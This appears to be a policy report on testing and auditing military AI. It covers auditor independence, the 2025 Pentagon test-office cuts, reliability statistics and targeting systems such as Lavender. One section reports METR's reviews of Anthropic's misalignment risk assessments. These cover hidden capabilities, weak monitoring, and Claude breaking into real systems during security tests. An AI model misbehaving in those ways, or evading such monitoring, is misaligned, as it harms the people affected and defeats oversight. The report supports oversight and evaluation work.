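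Where's Daddy? is harder for a reviewer to separate from its use. Buchan points out that tracking people to their homes creates an obvious risk to others who live there or nearby. He would have the review warn commanders about excessive civilian harm and require a careful assessment before each attack, including whether to wait or use a less destructive munition. These conditions help only if commanders follow them, and Article 36 does not provide for anyone to check whether they do.

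A reviewer should therefore approve a tool for a described use, stating who verifies each target, what information they must see, how much time they need and which kinds of target are excluded. Auditors can then compare the approval with operational records. Suppose the tank finder's approval requires an analyst to watch 30 seconds of video before artillery fires on a detection. If the logs show that one analyst approved 400 detections in an hour, an average of nine seconds each, the unit is using the system outside its legal approval, even if the software is the version the lawyers reviewed.

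## How independent are the testers and auditors, and what can they see?

An auditor can compare a unit's logs with its legal approval only if the unit hands over the logs. The auditor must also be able to report a bad result without losing the job or the next contract. A formal title guarantees neither. The Nimrod work had an independent adviser, who signed it off without reading it. An official can judge independence more usefully by checking who pays the auditor, who appoints and dismisses them, who chooses the tests, who may publish the results, and who can see the data, the model and the logs.

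### The parts of independence

Suppose the maker of the tank finder hires a firm to test it. The firm wants another contract, so it has a reason to soften a bad result. If the maker also supplies the test images, it can leave out tanks parked under trees, and the firm's report will be accurate but misleading. If the maker can block publication, the army may never learn that an earlier firm got worse results. A firm that receives only the finished software cannot tell whether the test images were also in the training set.

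The main American testers and auditors differ on each of these points:

| Body | Who pays | Who appoints and dismisses | Who chooses the tests | Who may publish | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The company or its customer | The company | The company, within the contract | The company, within the contract and secrecy rules | The whole model, but often little of its use in the field |
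| Programme office | The military service buying the system | The service | The office, for developmental tests | The department decides | Whatever the contract provides |
| Service test agency | The same service | The service | The agency, under plans that the operational test office approves for major programmes | The department decides | The system in trials, and the model if the contract allows |
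| Operational test office | Congress, through the department's budget | The president, with the Senate's consent | It approves plans, and the services run the tests | The office, which must report to Congress | The department's test data |
| GAO | Congress | The president, with the Senate's consent, but only Congress can remove its head | It audits instead of testing | GAO, except for classified or sensitive details | Official records and staff |
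| Outside evaluator | Donors or a client | Its own board, though the developer can end its access | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement | Depends on the agreement | Whatever the developer grants |

The bodies furthest from the vendor are generally the freest to criticise a system but know the least about the model inside it. The Pentagon has little power to punish GAO, but GAO works mostly from documents and interviews and cannot force anyone to act on its findings. By August 2026 the Pentagon had addressed none of the 13 recommendations on test policy that GAO made the previous December, according to a letter from members of Congress released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

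An official can make up for some of these weaknesses by using more than one group of testers. The vendor might run thousands of trials of the tank finder, and the service's testers could then run a few hundred more with images the vendor has never seen. If the service's testers find a much higher error rate, the official should not rely on the vendor's figure.

### The 2025 cuts to the operational test office

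The defence secretary has great influence over the operational test office's staffing, even though Congress created the office and receives its reports. On 27 May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to reduce its civilian workforce. In its June 2026 review of the effects, GAO counted 126 authorised civilian positions before the order and 30 after it. Twenty of the 126 were vacant, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Some press reports at the time described a cut from about 94 people to 46, including military staff.

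By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 civilian positions, but unevenly. The cyber team had nine, one fewer than before the order, while the team for land and expeditionary warfare had five, down from 19. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Work on testing AI would naturally have belonged there.

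The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years in which it ranged between 237 and 266. Some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, so the cuts do not explain every removal.

The remaining staff had more to do, even with the shorter list. There were about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian position before the order and 5.8 immediately after it. With 45 positions and the same list, the figure is 3.8. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, would each have a higher load than these averages because the positions include managers and administrators.

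Action officers told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and they mentioned a particular gap in electronic warfare. This might mean that nobody at the office could judge whether a trial of the tank finder had realistically jammed the drone's video link. The officers also lost access to test data for about two months, because the order stopped work on a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit research organisation that manages the data. Cuts to secure workspaces made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

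Systems on the Pentagon's faster purchasing route (the middle tier of acquisition) receive the least attention. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of them, but by February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on its list. Action officers feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. The statute does not explicitly give the office oversight of these programmes, and GAO asked Congress to consider whether it should.

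GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. The evidence comes partly from officers who had lost colleagues and had reason to want them back, but the staffing figures and the gap in data access support their statements. GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that the office had missed. Such cases would be hard to find, because an office with fewer people examining weapons is also less likely to notice its own mistakes.

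The office lost influence as well as staff. Its senior civilian deputies had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped them in disputes with the services, but the reorganisation gave their duties to lower-ranking action officers, who took them on in addition to their existing jobs. The law requires an unclassified version of the office's annual report, but by 31 July 2026 all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to the lawmakers' letter. Congress has tried to protect the office's budget by requiring the secretary, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties.

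### Did the office duplicate other testers' work?

Hegseth's order cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon said the changes would return the office to its legal oversight role and place more trust in the services, which have their own test agencies. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes.

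In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), several former officials criticised the cut to the Pentagon's operational test office. William LaPlante, who ran acquisition under President Biden, said that programme managers and manufacturers may not tell the department whether they have tested a weapon properly. He doubted that the Air Force's own test agency would always have "the clout" to get a fault fixed, whereas Congress and the press take notice of the operational test office's annual report. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, described the incentive to cut it as "No testers, no failures".

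Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, partly agreed with Hegseth. He called the office "burdensome" and said its scope had grown enough that some reduction made sense. But he valued its work on test plans and its reputation in Congress as an honest broker. His view and LaPlante's carry some weight because both had been in charge of buying weapons for the Pentagon, and the office criticised those weapons programmes.

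Whether the office duplicated work depends on what it repeated. Flying the same trial twice may waste money, but having a second team check whether the first trial was realistic doesn't duplicate the trial. The Pentagon could strengthen its case by naming systems the office delayed without finding anything useful. In their August 2026 letter, the lawmakers said the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts and asked for any that existed.

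### Keeping the ability to check suppliers

Armies outside the United States also want AI quickly and have too few people who understand it. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concludes that states' legal duties and policy commitments require them to keep an independent ability to test suppliers' claims. The study is based on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop. Some of the project's money came from the Canadian and Dutch defence ministries, which buy military equipment.

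Goussac and Boulanin found states speeding up purchases by working more closely with suppliers, buying in repeated small steps, and trying different ways to establish that systems are lawful, safe and reliable. Each of these methods can help or hinder independent checks. Officers who work closely with the tank finder's developer learn what it can do, but after a year of shaping the product they may be poor judges of it. If the army buys a new version every month, it has more chances to test, provided the contract lets it refuse a version that fails.

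The study advises armies to write testable requirements before they invite bids, and to specify in the contract what the supplier must deliver and prove. For the tank finder, the contract might require the company to hand over the model for trials on secret army images, explain every change to the training data, and keep logs that auditors can read. If an army asks for this after signing, the company may refuse or charge extra. Britain's JSP 936 gives similar advice on access.

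Goussac and Boulanin also want states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, required documents and test procedures. Suppliers could then design for these requirements from the start, and outsiders could see how demanding a state is. But an enemy could learn from an exact error limit how often a particular weapon may fail, so a state could publish the test procedure and put the numbers in a classified annex.

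It is harder to tell how well states do any of this. The study reports that states' application of responsible-AI commitments in faster procurement "remains difficult to establish". A ministry may have skilled testers whose work is secret, or only a policy calling for them.

### What secrecy hides

Secrecy limits who can test a system as well as what they can see. Many of the researchers who best understand how language models fail have no security clearance, so they cannot examine a classified system or attend its trials. Those with clearance need a secure room to work in, which is why the loss of workspace at the operational test office matters. They usually cannot publish their findings, so other experts cannot correct their mistakes.

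Trade secrets also restrict what testers can see, and even a supplier that shares its data with testers may forbid them to write about it. When a system is both commercial and classified, the military and the supplier may each lack information the other has. Suppose a tank-detection system mistakes a tractor for a tank in combat. The army has footage of the error, but the company's engineers may not be allowed to watch it. The engineers know that the training set contained few tractors, which the army may have no right to find out. A reviewer needs both pieces of information to explain the error.

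The usual compromise is to give a trusted reviewer confidential access and publish only the conclusions. Commercial AI companies now do this with outside evaluators, and their recent experience shows that the usefulness of the arrangement depends heavily on its terms.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published its *Risk Report* on the dangers of its models. One section covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The section resembles a safety case, with numbered claims including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the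 harm if a model misbehaved.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They reviewed only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check it against the company's raw records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. After its comments, they made only minor changes that did not affect their conclusions.

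The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

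The review's reasons matter as much to an official as its verdict. If a system is safe mainly because it cannot do much, its next version may not be safe. An approval based on this review should therefore expire when the model becomes more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same.

METR's independence is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. These ties could soften its judgement, but in May METR (2026) wrote that another part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. This is evidence that METR will criticise the company, but it does not answer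 the objection that METR can't make Anthropic change anything.

In the autumn, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It gave up its veto over what the team publishes, though it can still require redactions. The first results appeared on 5 November. One of them, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from AI that automates research, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

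The wider access came with more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Although METR knew far more in November, readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust than in October, when the reviewers had seen little but could publish everything they wrote.

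Requests from outsiders can also expose gaps in a company's own checks. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company noticed the gap only while collecting files to share with METR, the outside reviewer, and might not have looked again without that review.

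### Carrying the method over to classified systems

A military could adopt the same separation between what a reviewer sees and what the public reads. A cleared team could examine the tank finder's model, training records and raw logs, then give its full report to the approving official and the congressional committees that oversee the programme. The operational test office's annual reports already follow this arrangement by law.

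A statement about redactions like METR's would also be useful in the public summary of a classified review. It could say whether the programme office removed anything and whether the reviewers' conclusion depended on what was removed. This would reveal little about the weapon, unless its existence is secret. The reviewers should write the statement themselves, because the programme office has an interest in calling its own deletions unimportant.

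METR needs Anthropic's consent for access, but the Pentagon can make access to a model and its logs a condition of payment. This works best while several suppliers are competing, because a threat to cancel the contract is less believable once brigades depend on one company's software.

Other parts of the method would transfer badly. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies may be premature, because they do not make standard safety claims that someone can clearly confirm or refute. An army avoids this problem when it asks whether the tank finder detects 90 percent of the tanks in an agreed set of images, but not when it asks whether an AI agent will always stay within its orders. Secrecy would also make a wrong answer harder to correct. Anyone could read METR's October review and dispute its reasoning, as critics dispute its independence.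 Few people outside a classified programme could read and challenge its reviews, so it matters more that the programme's managers can't dismiss the reviewers or edit the report before the approving official reads it.

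## How much testing supports a claim about rare failures?

Even independent testers with full access to a system need many trials to show that an error is rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that it happens less than once in 1,000 cases, they need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. To show that it happens less than once in a million cases, they need about 3 million. Both figures assume that the trials resemble the conditions of use, which an enemy can change.

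Suppose artillery will fire on the tank finder's detections, so the army requires the software to mistake fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for military ones. The testers have pictures of cars, buses, lorries and tractors, and must decide how many the software has to classify correctly to pass.

### The zero-failure rule

Call the probability of a mistake p. The software gets one civilian vehicle right with probability 1 − p, and n vehicles in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the trials are independent. The testers want software that only just misses the requirement, with p = 0.001, to have little chance of passing. If C is the confidence they want, that chance should be no more than 1 − C:

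(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of error-free trials that will do:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95 percent confidence (C = 0.95) that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials (p = 0.001) requires n = 2,995 trials without a failure. A limit of 1 in 100 requires 299. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also uses this second figure for tests of language models. At 95 percent confidence, dividing three by the limit gives roughly the number of trials needed.

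Good software can easily fail a test that allows no errors. A version that errs on 1 vehicle in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the army allows, still has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one error in 2,995 trials. If the testers run about 4,750 trials instead, they can allow one error, and this version would pass 92 percent of the time. They have to choose the rule in advance, because if they plan for 2,995 trials and extend the test only after seeing an error, software that errs at exactly the army's limit has nearly an 8 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

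Testers need even more trials if they want to estimate the error rate rather than just pass or fail the software. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula based on the width of the margin of error. If testers expect about 1 mistake in 2,000 vehicles and want the top of a 95 percent interval to be 1 in 1,000, they need roughly 7,700 trials by this formula.

### Repeated scenes and the wrong mix

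Three thousand images are seldom 3,000 independent trials. A drone circling a market may take 100 pictures of the same parked buses, and if the software misreads a bus in one picture, it will probably misread it in the next. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with the formula

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of images per scene and r is the correlation between errors within a scene, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Suppose the testers have 3,000 images from 30 scenes, 100 from each, and r is 0.1. The divisor is 10.9, so the images are worth about 275 independent trials. If the software makes no mistakes, the testers can claim an error rate below about 1 in 90, which is far from 1 in 1,000.

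Taking more pictures of the same markets would hardly help. At this correlation, images from 30 scenes are equivalent to at most 300 independent trials, however many the drone takes. Ten images from each of 570 scenes would be equivalent to 3,000.

The formula is only approximate for rare errors, and the correlation r is hard to know. A test without errors provides no data on whether errors cluster, so the testers have to estimate r from the failures of earlier versions or make a cautious guess. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that an error-free test can sometimes justify less confidence than a test with a few errors. If errors come in clusters, an error-free test may only mean that the test missed the clusters.

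The images also need to match the places where the army will fight. Suppose 2,700 images show desert roads and 300 show farmland, and the software makes three mistakes, all on farmland. The raw error rate is 1 in 1,000. If half the vehicles on the mission will be on farmland, the expected rate is 1 in 200. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends reweighting existing results this way to match a model of how often each condition will occur. The correction depends on the army's forecast of where it will fight, and it cannot supply results for terrain that the testers never photographed.

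### Why most marks can still be wrong

Even with a low error rate on civilian vehicles, most of the software's marks can be wrong if the base rate, the share of all vehicles that are targets, is low. Suppose 1 vehicle in 1,000 on a road is a target, and an early version of the software detects 99 percent of targets and wrongly marks 1 percent of civilian vehicles. Among 100,000 vehicles, it marks 99 of the 100 targets and 999 of the 99,900 civilian vehicles. Only 99 of its 1,098 marks, or about 9 percent, are right.

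If a later version mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000, the most the army allows, about half its marks on this road will be right. For 90 percent of them to be right, it could mistake only about 1 civilian vehicle in 9,000, and testers would need about 27,000 error-free trials to show that. Near a front line where half the vehicles are military, 99 percent of the marks would be right even with the early version. An artillery commander therefore needs to know the expected traffic as well as the test result.

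The problem does not show up in overall accuracy. On the quiet road, the early version classifies 99 percent of vehicles correctly, but a program that never marked anything would score 99.9 percent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a similar loss of detail in failure records, using the example of a monitor in a self-driving car that can brake needlessly or fail to brake. It shows that a log recording only that the monitor failed, and not how, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use it cautiously. Similarly, four errors in 50,000 by the tank finder could be four missed tanks or four buses marked for artillery.

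### The reported sample check of Lavender

The best-known public account of a military checking an AI system by random sampling concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marks people as suspected members of armed groups. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and judged it 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the system about two weeks into the war in Gaza. One officer recalled that it marked 37,000 people at its peak.

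If the sample contained 400 people, the margin of error was about three percentage points either way, so sampling error is not the main concern. An error rate of 10 percent among the 37,000 people marked means about 3,700 were marked wrongly. That is only about 1 in 600 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, which would look like a low false-alarm rate. But because most residents do not belong to an armed group, even a rate that low is enough to make one mark in ten wrong.

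The estimate also applies only to the settings that the staff sampled. The system gives people a score from 1 to 100, and the officers told +972 Magazine that the army lowered the threshold for attack on days when it ran short of targets. At times the army also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, which brought in police and civil defence workers. People with lower scores resemble known members less closely, so the error rate among them was probably higher. The army would have needed a new sample after each change to estimate the new error rate.

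It is also hard to know whether the system's marks were correct, because the staff could compare them only with other intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the system learns from people already under suspicion and looks for others like them in a population whose status is mostly unconfirmed. The staff reportedly checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

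The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed this account in a reply to the Guardian. They denied using AI to identify "terrorist operatives", described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. If analysts do this, 10 percent would be the error rate before human review, and the number of people wrongly attacked would depend on how many errors the analysts caught. The officers, however, described spending about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

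Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the system, the sample and the approval records. Human Rights Watch found a 2023 presentation in which an Israeli officer described using machine learning to rate people by their suspected links to militant groups. It believes the tool was Lavender or one based on the same technology. The presentation is evidence against the claim that no such system exists, but it does not support the 90 percent figure. Ynetnews also reported that figure but cited the Guardian, so its article is not independent confirmation.

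### Conditions outside the sample

More trials cannot reveal a failure that occurs only in conditions the testers leave out. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program that had worked well in ideal conditions. Its developers had given it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, and Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

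The 90 percent in the headline was the program's own estimate of how likely it was to be right, not a test score. Many recognition systems produce such an estimate with each answer. These estimates can be useful if testers have compared them with actual results, but here they did not show that the conditions had changed. An operator who trusted only high-confidence marks would have accepted many wrong ones.

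Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets. His brief account does not give the number of trials. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test. The case still illustrates the problem, because a million error-free trials at the oblique angle would not have predicted the result from overhead.

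### Why an enemy breaks the calculation

Testers can estimate how often each kind of weather or traffic will occur, but not how often an enemy will create the conditions that cause mistakes. The National Academies committee warns that camouflage, concealment and deception can work against an Air Force system even when its cyber defences are strong.

Suppose the software misidentifies 1 in 20 civilian vehicles that carry a certain striped tarpaulin, but almost no others. If 1 vehicle in 100 has such a tarpaulin, the overall error rate is 1 in 2,000 and the software meets the army's requirement. An enemy who wants the artillery to waste shells, or to kill civilians and discredit the army, could raise the error rate to 1 in 20 by giving every driver in the district one of these tarpaulins.

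The testers could cover the known conditions by running the full test in each one. For 50 combinations of load, light and viewing angle, this would take about 150,000 independent trials. If the software passed them all, the army could claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for every combination on the list, whichever one the enemy chose. The claim wouldn't cover combinations missing from the list, which the enemy has good reason to look for.

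A red team can search beyond the list, but its attacks are not a random sample, so the zero-failure rule does not apply when the team finds no failures. Applying the formula to fifty unsuccessful attacks would give an upper limit of about 6 percent on the failure rate, but that number has no useful meaning.

Kaur suggests judging a team's failure differently, by how much more often the team would succeed against a weak system than a sound one. If it breaks 90 percent of weak systems and 10 percent of sound ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against a sound system as against a weak one. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 items to provide equally strong evidence that a model's rate of harmful answers was 1 in 2,000, not 1 in 1,000. But if the team breaks 90 percent of both kinds of system, its failure is not evidence either way.

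Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, chose these percentages for illustration. Nobody knows the real ones for a particular team. An army could estimate them by planting weaknesses in some copies of the tank finder and giving the team a mixture of altered and unaltered copies without saying which were which. The results would show how good the team was at finding weaknesses like the planted ones, but not how high an error rate a new kind of attack could cause.

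### The limits of testing very reliable software

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures in aircraft and nuclear power stations long before machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a computer whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be one in a billion. Such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

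Repairing faults as they appear still takes too much testing when the required failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent with one bug removed to less than 0.1 percent with six removed. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

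In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. The average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Engineers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less.

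They also calculated that, for someone with no other information, a period without failures leaves an even chance of a failure within another period of the same length. If the tank finder has passed 3,000 trials without an error, and a brigade's drones see 3,000 civilian vehicles a day, a commander with no other evidence should expect about an even chance of a mistake on the first day.

The army can test faster than the aircraft engineers could, because software can process stored images quickly. At ten images a second, 3 million would take three and a half days. But the army lacks 3 million independent images with correct labels. If a person took ten seconds to label each one, the labelling would take more than 8,000 hours. If the labellers were wrong about 1 vehicle in 1,000, they would make a thousand times as many mistakes as software that just met the one-in-a-million limit.

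Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt was now whether the simulation and the method of judging its results could be trusted. They still thought their main conclusion was valid, though they said they had never set one numerical limit for all systems. What testers can show depends on the system, the money available and the other evidence.

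Littlewood and Strigini argued that a calculation is useful even if it justifies only limited confidence, because the official must then decide openly whether the risk is acceptable. They disagreed with some experts they respected, who rejected numerical failure estimates altogether because design faults seemed impossible to quantify and asking for figures invited self-delusion. They also disagreed with those who used the same difficulty to defend certification based on good engineering practice alone. Their argument is persuasive for the tank finder. The army can realistically test a limit of 1 in 1,000 for ordinary traffic, but if a commander wants one in a million, the calculation shows that test images alone will not be enough.

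### Adding evidence from before the test

Passing a test with 95 percent confidence does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the software is good enough. Suppose companies offer the army 100 tank finders, of which 90 err on 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 and ten err on 1 in 10,000. In a test of 2,995 trials with no errors allowed, about four or five of the 90 bad products and seven of the ten good ones would pass, so more than a third of those that passed would be bad. To judge how likely a product that passed is to be good, the official needs some idea of how likely it was to be good before the test.

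Bayesian statistics combines such prior evidence with test results. The usual methods require the assessor to assign a probability to every possible error rate before testing, which few people could honestly do. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, an assessor might only be 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below some figure. The method considers every set of probabilities consistent with this belief and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. The paper also extends the method to systems that make some errors in testing, as AI usually does.

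Suppose an assessor has reason to think that the tank finder errs on no more than 1 civilian vehicle in 10,000. The table shows how many independent, error-free trials the method then requires for 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000:

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | about 4,810 |
| 50 percent | about 3,270 |
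| 80 percent | about 1,730 |
| 90 percent | about 830 |

Good prior evidence can make most of the testing unnecessary, but a sceptical assessor needs more trials than the zero-failure rule requires. If an assessor is 80 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 but has no reason to think it is any lower, testing adds nothing under the pessimistic assumption. This is because the 80 percent probability could lie entirely at 1 in 1,000 and the other 20 percent just above it, and no practical test could tell the two rates apart. Salako and Zhao add that when trials may be correlated, an assessor who starts with too little confidence can lose confidence as successful tests accumulate. They also found that each failure greatly increases the testing needed.

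The prior confidence can come from a contractor's track record. If its last eight recognition systems all met their targets, and nothing else is known, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next one a (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 percent, chance of success. This assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and a model trained for a different theatre may not be. Mathematical proofs can also help where they are possible. The Department of Defense recommends them as a complement to physical tests, though a proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something important on the battlefield.

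Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence brings a modest gain, well short of what the most demanding requirements need. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. The assessor must essentially believe this before the test starts. An official who reads that the tank finder needed only 830 trials should therefore ask who supplied the 90 percent, what records support it, and whether that person gains if the army buys the software.

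## How is a test protocol designed for a mission-critical system?

A test protocol is a plan, written before the main tests begin, that specifies what a system must do, how testers will check it and which results would keep it out of service. For a mission-critical system, planners choose tests based on the mission and the harm a failure could cause. Anyone who claims in advance that the system is good must write down the claim and the reasons for it before seeing the results.

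The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, as the tank finder does, and excludes generative AI. The department's 2025 guidebook contains guidance for developmental testers, and a companion volume, the *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), covers autonomous systems. Neither the manual nor the first guidebook sets error rates, so each programme has to work out its own.

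### From the mission to a threshold

The planners first describe, in words a commander would use, the mission and the harms to avoid. The tank finder's mission might be to help artillery hit enemy tanks before they move. The worst harm would be firing on civilians, but missing tanks or wasting shells on decoys would also hurt the brigade.

The planners then turn each of these into a measurable claim. A poor measure can ruin a system, as the Department of Defense illustrates with a hypothetical detector of chemical attacks. If the contract rewards the developer only for detecting attacks, training will penalize missed attacks and tolerate false alarms, possibly until the detector is useless. Standard scores such as F1 may not help, because F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, which commanders rarely value equally. The department suggests that developers train several experimental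 versions with different penalties for each kind of error. The army could then see how many extra false marks it must accept to find a few more tanks.

Planners also need to define comparisons with people precisely, since "detects tanks as well as a human" could refer to the best analyst or the average one, rested or exhausted. They could make the claim testable by comparing the system with 20 ordinary analysts who view the same images at the end of a shift. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, warns that even a precise technical measure may not match performance in operations and recommends revising the measures as development proceeds.

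Thresholds should be stricter where errors do more harm. Directive 3000.09 requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a weapon that never fires would not satisfy the directive.

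Suppose the drones see 3,000 civilian vehicles a day and the software marks 1 in 1,000 of them as tanks, which makes about 90 false marks a month. If analysts catch 90 percent, nine a month are still passed to the guns. A commander who will accept at most one a month could demand software that errs on only 1 vehicle in 9,000, or the army could add a second human check that also catches 90 percent, leaving about one. The second option requires far fewer trials, but the calculation assumes the two checks fail independently. Both people may mistake the same blurred picture of a tractor for a tank, so the testers should measure the checks together.

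### Choosing the conditions

The planners define the operating envelope in terms that a crew can check in the field, such as "daylight, no falling snow, below 1,500 metres, standard camera" rather than "good visibility", so that the crew knows when to stop relying on the software. Learned systems can also fail well inside the envelope, so the planners should list known gaps, such as a type of tractor that the software often mistakes for a tank.

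Within the envelope, a designed experiment varies several factors in a planned pattern so that testers can separate their effects. In the Air Force trial that General Simpson described, three factors changed at once. Testing all eight combinations of their old and new settings could have shown which caused the drop in accuracy.

The number of combinations of test conditions quickly becomes unmanageable. Five factors with four settings each, such as four kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather, give 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every interaction among a small number of factors. Sixteen well-chosen combinations include every pair of settings from different factors, and 64 include every group of three. The 16 would probably reveal that the software always fails in snow at a shallow angle, but they could miss a failure that also requires a particular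 camera. Testers also need to repeat each combination, because a single trial will usually miss an error that occurs one time in ten.

Learned models can behave erratically between tested points, so the Department of Defense expects testers to need more points, spread more widely, than standard designs provide. The CDAO suggested concentrating on extreme conditions and on those that were rare in the training data.

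The test images need as much planning as the flights. Under Manual 5000.101, developers use one set of data to train a model and another to tune it. They share a third set with the testers so that both groups measure the model consistently. The testers keep a separate, independent test set to themselves, which shares no examples with the other sets and includes both familiar and new conditions.

A good result reveals little about new conditions if the independent test images are too similar to the training images. The images can also be so different that the model fails without showing where its limits lie. Researchers are still developing ways to measure this similarity. The Department of Defense expects to rely mainly on experts to judge whether early data match the battlefield.

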